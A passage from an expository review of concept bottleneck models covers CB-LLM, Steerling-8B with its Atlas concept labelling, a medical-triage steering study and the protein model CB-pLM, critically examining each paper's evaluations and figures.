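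In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) classify a text only by its similarity to the concepts, without a trained concept predictor. This approach suits tasks with very few labelled examples.

### What people thought of the explanations

Sun and colleagues also asked online workers to judge CB-LLM's concepts in two tasks. In the first, workers saw a concept and the five texts that activated its unit most strongly, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. Three workers rated each of the five concepts with the strongest activations in each dataset.

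| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with correction | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Comparison | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

In the second task, workers saw one text with two explanations, each listing the five concepts that contributed most to a model's prediction. They preferred CB-LLM's explanation in 50% of cases and the other model's in about 29%. This task used five random texts per dataset, again with three workers for each.

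The paper describes the baseline for this comparison in two different ways. The main text names the model with Llama 3 labels, but the appendix describes randomly chosen texts and explanations. The appendix may be out of date, since the earlier version of the work did use a random baseline, and CB-LLM's ratings were 1.39 times as high. Beating random explanations would be a much smaller achievement than beating the model with Llama 3 labels.

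The ratings show that some units respond to texts that fit their names. The five texts for "good breakfast options", for example, are all about breakfast. But the first task covered only 20 of more than 1,100 concepts, and the researchers picked those with the strongest activations. A unit's top five texts also don't show how often it responds to texts that lack the concept.

The second task can't distinguish an explanation that fits the text from one that fits only the class. Workers saw the model's prediction and could cite greater relevance to it as a reason for preferring an explanation. A list of generic complaints may therefore look convincing beside any negative review.

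Some of Sun and colleagues' published explanations have this problem. For a favourable review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the concept that contributed most was "engaging podcasts", and the top five also included "quick and easy setup" and "thorough examinations". For a complaint about the price of a haircut, "excessive fees" was a good match, but "excessive ads" and "no valet service" were not. The correction may encourage such errors because, during training, it keeps every true-class concept with a positive score, however small.

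A more direct test compares the concept scores with separate labels for each text. Bhan and colleagues ran this test on CB-LLM and their own system, CT-CBM, both built on the language model BERT. The table gives accuracy followed by the F1 score for the concepts, both in percent.

| Dataset | BERT, no concepts | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.0 / 56.0 | 90.6 / 74.5 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 57.9 / 29.2 | 56.7 / 62.3 |
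| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.4 / 29.8 | 92.7 / 84.5 |

On film genres, CB-LLM was almost exactly as accurate as BERT, but its concept scores agreed poorly with the labels. The comparison with the labels somewhat disadvantages CB-LLM because Bhan and colleagues had to convert its continuous scores to yes or no. Another language model, Gemma 2 9B, produced the labels, so they also contain errors.

CT-CBM uses far fewer concepts than CB-LLM (14 compared with 68 for film genres). During training, it includes a side channel and adds concepts until the model does nearly as well without the channel, then removes it. It also favours concepts that are easy to detect in BERT's latent features, which partly explains its higher F1 scores. Correcting its concepts raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres and from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News.

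## Language models that generate text through concepts

A text classifier chooses once per document, usually among a few classes. A language model that generates text chooses a token, which is a word or piece of a word, at every position, and it has far more options. Steerling-8B, the largest model in this section, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. At each position, the model computes a logit for every token and converts the logits into probabilities.

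Named concepts help little with most choices of the next token. Suppose a sentence begins "The goalkeeper dived to her". The concept "football" makes "left" more likely than "lawyer", but it doesn't separate "left" from "right", and it doesn't help when the next token is "the" or a comma. A developer could add concepts such as "the next word is a direction", but a list long enough to settle every choice would be little more than a copy of the vocabulary. An incomplete list makes a classifier somewhat less accurate, but a text generator with a strict bottleneck could hardly produce a sentence with one.

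### Known and unknown concepts

In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced Concept Bottleneck Generative Models, which keep the named concepts but place other units beside them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise the design as

x → (c, u) → y.

Here c holds the known concepts, which are units trained on concept labels, and u holds the unknown concepts, which are units without labels that carry the remaining information used to produce the output. The unknown concepts are a side channel, but they are necessary for generating text.

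The unknown units bring the usual risk of a side channel. If they also encode football, switching off the "football" unit doesn't remove that information. The 2024 design therefore adds a loss that pushes the vectors for known and unknown concepts to be orthogonal (at right angles). This doesn't guarantee that the two sets of units carry different information, because an unknown unit could be active exactly when the "football" unit is, even if their vectors are orthogonal.

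### CB-LLM as a text generator

Sun and colleagues address this risk more directly in the version of CB-LLM that generates text. They start from Llama 3 8B and feed its latent features into two parallel layers, a bottleneck layer with one unit per concept and a layer of unlabelled units. A final linear layer computes the logits for the next token from both sets of units.

During training, a small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled units alone. At the same time, the unlabelled units learn to defeat it. If p₁, p₂, … are the classifier's probabilities for the concepts, the units minimise

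Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

which is lowest when every concept looks equally likely. With two concepts, it is 0 when the classifier is certain and −0.69 when it is split evenly. If this adversarial training succeeds, the unlabelled units no longer reveal the concept, so the output layer has to get it from the bottleneck. The classifier has no further use after training.

Sun and colleagues used the same four datasets as for classification and took the class labels as concepts, so each dataset had between two and 14 concepts. The bottleneck units' accuracy in identifying the right concept was less than one percentage point below that of a version of Llama 3 trained only to classify. To test steering, they set the unit for one class to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

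They also measured the text's perplexity under a second language model, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that model has for each next token. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steering success, adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success, no adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
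| Success by guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Perplexity, adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, no adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, ordinary Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training greatly improved steering on every dataset. Sun and colleagues describe the model without it as close to random, which is fair for SST2 but not for the last two datasets, where it did two and three times as well as guessing. They consider the differences in perplexity unimportant because text that isn't fluent can score around 500. But the steerable model's Yelp reviews had twice the perplexity of ordinary Llama 3's, and adversarial training doubled perplexity on SST2.

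They also built a chatbot with four concepts. Two units detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. Detection was right 99.96% of the time on the test set, and steering succeeded 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the units can steer replies to be either benign or toxic.

### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

CB-LLM has at most 14 concepts, so most of the text it generates has to come from the unlabelled units. Steerling-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters, has 33,732 known concepts. Guide Labs, a company co-founded by Ismail and Adebayo, trained it from scratch and released it in February 2026. No collection of text was already labelled with so many concepts, so the company built a system called Atlas to produce both the list of concepts and the labels.

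Atlas first splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small, describes each chunk with free-form tags, such as "fishing techniques" or "informative". Atlas groups the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discards about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral then names each remaining cluster, and several rounds of merging remove near-duplicates. Finally, a smaller model learns to assign the resulting concepts to any chunk and labels the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

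The labels are noisy. Madsen and colleagues had Mistral rate how well a sample of them fitted their chunks, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62, but the final labeller's concepts averaged 2.94, just below "moderately present". They counted any rating of 2 or more as a success, even if the concept had only a tangential connection to the text. Mistral was rating a system built on its own tags, although people who rated a small sample of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

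A separate study tested the concept names. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in each concept's chunks, and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and none in 17%. In a second round, people rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the name of a similar concept. The names therefore suit the texts Atlas groups together, but the study doesn't show that the units in Steerling respond to the same concepts.

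### Rebuilding the latent features

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts each block of 64 tokens as blanks and fills them in, most confident prediction first, rather than writing strictly from left to right. For each position, the network computes a hidden state, h, which is a list of 4,096 latent features. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer, but Steerling first splits it into three parts.

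Small networks compute a score between 0 and 1 for every known concept, ĉᵢ, and for every unknown concept, ûⱼ. Each concept also has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, with as many entries as h. The parts are

h_known = Σᵢ ĉᵢKᵢ,

h_unknown = Σⱼ ûⱼUⱼ,

r = h − h_known − h_unknown.

The residual, r, is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The output layer then receives the sum

h̄ = h_known + h_unknown + r.

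There are roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, about three times as many as known ones. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build the unknown concepts' vectors from only 256 shared directions, so the unknown part can never reproduce all 4,096 dimensions of h.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had earlier described the design without a residual, so every prediction had to pass through some concept, known or unknown. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual in a smaller model, but kept it because the model was clearly less capable without it.

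The output layer is linear. If w_y is its list of weights for token y, the token's logit is

ℓ_y = h_known · w_y + h_unknown · w_y + r · w_y.

The first term is a sum over concepts, so concept i contributes exactly ĉᵢ(Kᵢ · w_y). This is the same kind of sum as in the knee example at the start, but with a separate set of weights for each of 100,281 outputs. From mid-training onwards, the model uses only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unknown ones at each position, which limits the list of contributions to 160.

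### The purpose of each loss

The training loss has four terms:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep.

The first, L_LM, is the language-modelling loss. It trains the model to predict the hidden tokens from h̄, so that the text stays fluent.

L_concept ties the known units to their names. Atlas's labels state that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The loss therefore combines the scores of the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that at least one expresses the concept,

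ĉᵢ(chunk) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − ĉᵢ,ₜ),

and compares this with the label. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Small scores add up over a long chunk. If 60 tokens each score only 0.05, the combined score is already 0.95.

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of h that the labelled concepts leave out. Its target is h minus the known part computed from the correct labels. If the unknown part matched this target and the known scores were correct, the residual would be zero.

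The independence loss, L_indep, discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It measures how strongly the entries of h_known and h_unknown rise and fall together across positions. Unlike the 2024 orthogonality loss, it would penalise an unknown unit that was active exactly when "football" was, but it detects only linear relationships.

Madsen and colleagues also randomly dropped the residual during training so that the model couldn't depend on it too heavily. To protect against leakage, they sometimes replaced the predicted known part with the one that the correct labels give, as in independent training. They did this at every step at first, about half the time by the end of pretraining, and never by the end of mid-training. Labels aren't available when people use the model, so they phased the replacement out, but this left the last stages of training without the protection.

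### What the concepts cost

To test whether the concept module makes a model worse, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the module, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They conclude that it makes models slightly worse, by an amount that doesn't change with scale. Ismail and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from three sizes of each type of model, whose average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without concepts.

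It is hard to estimate from small models how much adding concepts would worsen a large model's loss. The list of concepts stays the same length at every size, so the concept module makes up 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% of Steerling. The module handicaps the smallest models most, which makes loss appear to fall faster with compute when concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A formula that allows for curvature in the trend predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, while a straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The curved formula therefore predicts a large concept model's loss fairly well, but it does not show how well an 8-billion-parameter model would have done without concepts.

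The comparison with other developers' models doesn't settle this either, because they used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The six other models average 57.8%, about 6 percentage points above Steerling, and the best of them is nearly 16 points above it. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%, widening the average gap to about 12 points.

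### How much passes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues also measured how much of each prediction comes from the concept module. They take the absolute size of the known, unknown and residual terms in the logit and compute

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|).

The table gives this share at three stages, along with two other measures. Overlap is the independence loss on held-out text; lower is better. Name fit is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name matches the tokens it promotes most.

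| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Residual | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Overlap of known and unknown | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Name fit | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The first row combines named and unnamed concepts. A model could score 85% with the named concepts contributing almost nothing, because the unnamed ones learn to reproduce everything the labels leave out. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a combined share of over 84% and concludes that editing concepts changes what the model does, but the combined figure doesn't show this for the named concepts. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which again shows that the two kinds of concept together carry most of the information.

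In the scaling study, all four interpretability measures (the three in the table and the concept loss) improved with compute. Madsen and colleagues report that the overlap in Steerling was lower than predicted from the small models (1.55 against 2.16). However, that prediction used compute alone. A second formula, which takes model size and training data separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62, so by that standard the overlap was much worse than expected. The overlap also rose sharply late in pretraining, when the program was substituting correct labels less often, and nearly doubled during instruction tuning.

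### Exact sums and correct labels

The three terms of the logit always add up exactly because of how the residual is defined. The residual r is what remains after subtracting the other two parts from h, so the sum h̄ equals h for any concept scores and vectors. An invented example shows the logit for the token "goal" in a trained model and in one with random concept vectors.

| Part | Trained vectors | Random vectors |
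|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both columns are exact, but they differ in the share that comes from the concept module, which is 85% in the first and about 13% in the second. The first share would still be 85% if somebody swapped the names "football" and "cookery", because the calculation doesn't use the names.

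Madsen and colleagues make this distinction by calling an explanation causally faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing a unit, and semantically faithful if the unit's description is also right. In their example, a unit named "sports" also encodes gender. Exact sums can't reveal this leakage because they give the unit's total contribution, regardless of what it encodes.

Evidence about the labels has to come from other measurements. Guide Labs reports that the known units detect their concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it. However, the reference labels come from Atlas, so this figure measures agreement with a labeller whose output averaged 2.94 out of 5. The name-fit rating of 3.77 is more independent, since no loss in pretraining tied a concept's vector to particular words. It suggests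 that many names suit the tokens their concepts promote, but it doesn't show what else a unit encodes.

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, favours building concepts into language models but argues that this doesn't settle whether the model encodes a concept or only something correlated with it. One test she suggests is to retrain a model from a different random starting point and check whether the same concepts reappear. Steerling's list of concepts is fixed in advance, so their names would reappear automatically and the test would have to compare how the units behave.

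### Two ways to steer

The simplest intervention overwrites a concept score, as in the knee model. If a person changes ĉᵢ to c′ᵢ and keeps the residual fixed, the logit of each token y changes by exactly

(c′ᵢ − ĉᵢ)(Kᵢ · w_y).

If the program recomputed the residual after the edit, the new residual would cancel the change completely. Ismail and colleagues present such edits as the design's main advantage over prompting, because they directly change the variables that determine the output.

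This edit is less powerful than one in the knee model, where the concepts come before the decision. Steerling's concepts come after the last layer of the main network, so any reasoning at that position is already complete. Raising "drug interaction" makes words associated with drug interactions more likely, but it can affect the network's assessment of whether the patient's two medicines are safe together only indirectly, once the new words have become part of the text.

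Madsen and colleagues intervene earlier. They scale the concept's vector to length 1, multiply it by a strength γ, and add it to the latent features at every layer from a chosen one onwards, so later layers can respond to it. To suppress a concept, they also lower the logits of the tokens it promotes. They don't change the logits of the tokens it opposes, because subtracting the concept would make those tokens more likely. When they tried subtracting "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely.

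The method was tested on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The ratings were combined using their harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
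| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the pretrained model lowered the quality of its text, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such edits in training. During mid-training, they added short phases in which they injected a concept and trained the model to activate its unit and produce words typical of it. This improved steering, but only enough to match what a plain prompt had achieved before.

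### A test in medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether steering could correct consequential mistakes. Steerling had to assess 400 short clinical cases and recommend what to do in each. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half came from real patient messages. A panel of physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard that required action, such as an allergic emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs.

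It detected 51 of the 144 hazards. For the steering test, Basu and colleagues focused on the physician-written cases, where it had detected 47 hazards and missed 85. They selected 20 concepts for each case and overwrote the concepts' scores with values from 0 to 1. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) |
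|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but realistic value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

The best of the fixed values, shown in the first row, broke more detections than it corrected and did not differ significantly from the random control (p = 0.84). It is also strange that setting hazard concepts to zero would help the model detect hazards, which suggests that the concepts' meanings had little to do with the changes.

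Chance may account for much of the pattern. For the baseline, Basu and colleagues had the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. They probably did the same in this test, since they mention deterministic output only for two methods on another model. With random sampling, small changes can lead to a different response. If each answer had been drawn again with the original 36% chance of flagging a hazard, about 30 misses would have become detections and about 30 detections would have become misses. The random control came close, with 26 and 29.

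In the same work, Basu and colleagues trained a probe on the latent features of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers detected 45% of the hazards. They conclude that a model can encode the answer internally without acting on it. Because the probe used Qwen's features, its AUC doesn't show whether Steerling encoded the answer.

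Even for Qwen, the figure probably overstates the model's medical knowledge. Physicians' vignettes supplied 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, so a probe that recognised only the source of a text would reach an AUC of about 83%. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer, where the network has done little processing, so some of what it detected may have been writing style.

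### Possible replies

One reply to Basu and colleagues is that they used the February release, a base model that had not yet had instruction tuning, for a task that depended on following instructions. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Correcting a concept can't be expected to fix a model that is close to guessing. A weaker reply is that this version had no training in steering. It had been trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, the same number as the mid-trained model, so it had probably been through the phases that included steering. But in those phases the model was trained to respond to injected vectors, not to overwritten scores.

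The scoring was crude because a program counted a hazard as detected only if the response contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". It missed responses such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, but Steerling's only from 35% to 43%, with slightly more false alarms. Basu and colleagues argue that the same flaw affects the results with and without steering. That removes the obvious source of bias, but noisy scoring still makes a real effect harder to find.

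The choice of concepts is a more serious weakness. Basu and colleagues chose the 20 whose average scores differed most between detected and missed hazards, usually within the same category, rather than picking them by name as a doctor would. The chosen concepts averaged 0.053 in the detected cases and 0.051 in the missed ones. This gap is so small that the selection may have been little better than random, in which case a tie with the random control would be unsurprising. Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, but Atlas covers general text and only about 8% of its concepts are medical.

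Basu and colleagues explain the failure differently. They infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output because 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01. This doesn't follow, because with 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% is about 27 per case, a reasonable number for a short text. An average score of 0.05 also doesn't mean that a concept is absent, because the concept loss adds up small scores over a chunk.

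The last reply is that they used the wrong kind of steering. They overwrote scores after the final layer, whereas the developers' later method acts on earlier layers and might influence the decision itself. But Ismail and colleagues had advertised overwriting scores, so the test was a fair check of the claims at the time. The later method would need its own test, because Madsen and colleagues measured whether the text expressed a chosen concept, and a response can mention allergic reactions repeatedly and still advise the patient to wait.

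## Protein models: a domain with measurable concepts

A short program can calculate some properties of a protein from the protein itself. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses such properties as concepts in a model called CB-pLM. They are much easier to check than a text concept such as "drug interaction". Nobody can measure exactly how strongly a paragraph expresses that concept, so the developers of Steerling relied on another language model's ratings to check their steering.

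A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long. There are 20 standard kinds, each with its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string such as MKTAYIAKQR. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A masked protein language model learns from such strings by filling in hidden letters. Given MKTAY?AKQR, it assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids at the gap. To design a protein, a user can hide some letters of an existing one and replace them using the model's predictions.

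### Concepts from formulas and databases

CB-pLM has 718 concepts. Some come from annotations in protein databases, such as the biological process a protein takes part in. Others come from formulas in Biopython, a free software library whose protein analysis module Benita (2003) wrote. One of them, GRAVY, measures how strongly a protein repels water. Each amino acid has a fixed value, from −4.5 for arginine (R) to 4.5 for isoleucine (I), and GRAVY is the average over the chain:

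GRAVY = (1/n) Σₜ v(aₜ),

where n is the number of amino acids and v(aₜ) is the value of the one at position t. Several other formulas only count letters. The table applies them to the ten-letter string above, and then to the same string with its isoleucine replaced by lysine (K).

| Property | Calculation | MKTAYIAKQR | MKTAYKAKQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAVY | Average of the values | −0.78 | −1.62 |
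| Aromaticity | Share of F, W and Y | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Helix fraction | Share of E, M, A, L and K | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sheet fraction | Share of V, I, Y, F, W, L and T | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Helices and sheets are two common shapes that stretches of a protein fold into. The formulas count the amino acids that tend to occur in each shape and don't use the folded structure itself.

The instability index is the sum of the values assigned to each pair of neighbouring amino acids, multiplied by 10/n. By convention, a protein with an index above 40 is classed as unstable.

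Unlike a language model's labels, properties calculated from a protein's sequence need almost no computing time and have no labelling noise, because the same formula always gives the same number for the same sequence. Database annotations have neither advantage. A blank entry often means that nobody has studied the protein, so entering zero would teach the model that the protein lacks a function it may have. Researchers usually leave missing labels out of the concept loss, so the model can still learn from an unannotated protein's masked amino acids and calculated properties.

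### From concept scores to amino acids

CB-pLM follows the 2024 generative design, with named concepts, unlabelled units and the orthogonality loss. The map from both sets of units to the predicted amino acids is linear. Leaving out the bias, the logit for amino acid a at hidden position t has the form

ℓₜ(a) = Σᵢ ĉᵢ wᵢ(a) + uₜ · v_a,

where ĉᵢ is the score for concept i, wᵢ(a) is its weight for amino acid a, uₜ holds the unlabelled information at that position, and v_a holds the corresponding weights.

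A property such as GRAVY describes the whole protein, so its score is the same at every position, and changing it shifts the logit of a given amino acid by the same amount everywhere. In an invented example, lowering the GRAVY score takes 0.5 from the logit of leucine, which repels water, and adds 0.5 to that of lysine, which attracts it, at every position. But many proteins need water-repelling amino acids in their core to hold their shape. The unlabelled part can account for such differences between positions.

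| Position | Leucine before | Lysine before | Leucine after | Lysine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the surface | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| In the core | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The edit changes which amino acid is more likely on the surface but not in the core. The concept determines the direction of the change, and the unlabelled units largely determine where it happens.

A designer who wants to replace glutamate with an amino acid that repels water less doesn't need a neural network to find the candidates, because only lysine and arginine have lower hydrophobicity values. The model adds an estimate of which replacement would look natural at that position in the protein. That estimate comes mostly from the unlabelled units, whose contribution isn't tied to any named concept.

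### Size, fluency and control

Ismail and colleagues trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. They report that perplexity and performance on other prediction tasks were comparable to those of ordinary masked protein models. This result is better than Steerling's, although the unlabelled units could account for most of the accuracy here too.

They also described these as the largest concept bottleneck models trained at the time. Steerling, a later model, has more parameters and more concepts. Madsen and colleagues note that the design has also spread to models that generate single-cell data.

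Ismail and colleagues tested how well CB-pLM can be controlled in more than 80 experiments, each of which tried to change one or several properties of a protein. Intervening on CB-pLM changed the desired properties three times as much as using the baselines did. The baselines were conditional models, which receive the desired value as an extra input but can ignore it. CB-pLM is less able to ignore the value because the concept score feeds directly into the logits.

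The size of a change is an incomplete measure of success. A program allowed to replace 10 amino acids in a protein of 200 can lower GRAVY by at most 10 × 9/200 = 0.45, by turning ten isoleucines into arginines. No model could do better on this measure, but the change would probably ruin the protein. A fair test must also check whether the result still looks like a natural protein. Ismail and colleagues considered both in a design task based on siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, which aimed to lower GRAVY while keeping the sequence natural.

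The bottleneck layer also doesn't prevent users from requesting computed properties that conflict. Phenylalanine, tryptophan and tyrosine (F, W and Y) count towards both aromaticity and the sheet fraction, so a protein's sheet fraction can never be lower than its aromaticity. A user can still set the aromaticity unit to 0.4 and the sheet unit to 0.2. The model will produce a protein, but no protein could match the request. De Felice and colleagues described the same problem using the example of fire and smoke, but here the link between the concepts follows from how they are calculated.

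Ismail and colleagues give the possibility of real-world experiments as one reason for working on proteins. The threefold figure, however, comes from a program that scored the generated strings with the same formulas used to produce the training labels. This is a sound test of whether the model can control GRAVY, but it doesn't show whether GRAVY was worth controlling.

### Debugging with 20 weights

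The linear map gives each concept one weight for each amino acid. A biochemist can compare these 20 weights with the concept's intended meaning. Ismail and colleagues present this as a way to debug the model. For instance, the aromaticity unit should have high weights for phenylalanine, tryptophan and tyrosine. If those weights are close to zero, raising the aromaticity score won't produce more aromatic proteins, however accurately the model predicts aromaticity.

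Such a check could catch errors like one in Biopython. Before version 1.82, its function for helices and sheets returned the two fractions in the wrong order. The definitions in the appendix to the CB-pLM paper appear to follow the older version. If the labels did too, the "helix" unit learned to track amino acids that favour sheets.

Concept accuracy would not expose the mistake, because the unit would agree with its labels. The intervention test would also miss it, because raising "helix" would raise the number that the program reports as the helix fraction. But a biochemist who looked at the weights would see that the "helix" unit favours valine and isoleucine, and would probably suspect a mistake. Few image models can be checked this easily, because their concepts rarely connect to outputs whose properties are so well known.

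### Why proteins suited the design

In the knee and bird models, the concepts describe the input, and the output is a separate judgement about it. In CB-pLM, the computed concepts describe the finished protein, including the letters the model has to predict. This makes them far more informative about those letters than a concept like "football" is about the next word of a sentence. In MKTAY?AKQR, the nine visible letters have values that sum to −12.3. If the complete string has a GRAVY of −0.78, its ten values must sum to −7.8, so the missing letter has a value of 4.5 and can only be isoleucine. When many letters are hidden, GRAVY no longer identifies each one, but it still restricts the possible combinations.

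The same arrangement lets a program check every intervention by examining the finished protein. Most other data, including sensor recordings, don't allow this. Protein engineers were using these properties long before CB-pLM, so its developers didn't need a language model to come up with the concepts.

Concept labels need to be quick to obtain because training requires them for a huge number of proteins. Bhandari, Gardner and Lim (2020), in *Solubility-Weighted Index*, timed several programs that predict whether a protein will dissolve. Simple averages over the chain took negligible time. DeepSol, which uses neural networks, took about 35 minutes per protein, so labelling a million proteins one after another would take more than 65 years. Labelling any concept that needs a laboratory test would take far more resources.

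### Computable properties and biological function

Easily computed properties can be weak predictors of what engineers care about. For example, engineers often lower GRAVY hoping to make a protein more soluble. Bhandari and colleagues tested nine standard properties calculated with Biopython, including GRAVY, against laboratory results for 12,216 proteins produced in the bacterium *E. coli*, each recorded as soluble or insoluble. The best predictor was an estimate of the protein's flexibility, with an AUC of only 0.67, and GRAVY did worse. A model could therefore control GRAVY perfectly and still often fail to make a protein soluble.

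Bhandari and colleagues improved on GRAVY with an index of the same form, an average of one value per amino acid. They chose the 20 values to fit the laboratory results, which raised the AUC to 0.71 on proteins held out from the fitting. For a developer who cares about solubility, this index would be a better concept than GRAVY and no harder to compute. Its accuracy is still limited, because a simple average leaves out much of what affects solubility.

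Averages and letter counts don't depend on the order of the amino acids. Shuffling a protein's amino acids doesn't change its GRAVY, aromaticity, or helix and sheet fractions, but the shuffled chain would almost certainly not fold into the same shape or do the same job. The 152-amino-acid example protein in Biopython's documentation has a calculated helix fraction of 0.33, but it is a fibroblast growth factor, a type of protein that folds mostly into sheets and has hardly any helix.

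Changing a single amino acid can matter just as much. Some enzymes that cut other proteins depend on one serine, and replacing it with alanine destroys nearly all their activity. In an enzyme of 300 amino acids, this replacement raises GRAVY by 2.6/300, or less than 0.01, and leaves aromaticity unchanged, so an explanation in terms of these concepts would not account for the lost activity.

The database annotations describe a protein's function more closely than the easily measured concepts do, but they are harder to verify. If a user sets a unit for a biological process and the model generates a new protein, no formula can establish whether the protein takes part in that process. Another trained model could estimate this, but it would make errors of its own, so a firm answer would need an experiment.

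### Control without explanation

Controlling a protein model doesn't require a concept layer. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) automatically described the biological properties that each neuron responds to in already trained models, then used the neurons' activations to steer generation. This moved proteins towards chosen values of molecular weight and the instability index. They also steered towards structural features such as helices and zinc fingers, which are small folds held together by a zinc atom. Their tests differed from those of Ismail and colleagues, so the results don't show which method gives better control.

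CB-pLM's predictions are easier to explain because its linear map gives the exact contribution of each concept to each predicted letter. If the model proposes tyrosine at some position and aromaticity contributes 0.8 to its logit, that explains part of the model's choice. A biochemist may also want to know whether the tyrosine holds the protein's shape or touches the molecule the protein is meant to bind. The aromaticity score doesn't show this because it is the same at every position, so any relevant information about the position has to come from the unlabelled units.

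## Time series: what counts as a concept in a signal

A time series, a sequence of measurements over time, rarely comes with a ready-made vocabulary of concepts like the one for proteins. Most people can point to the beak in a photograph of a bird, but a curve of hourly electricity demand has no agreed parts. One engineer might divide a week of demand into morning peaks and a weekend dip, while another might divide it differently. Neither list would help describe a heartbeat or an exchange rate.

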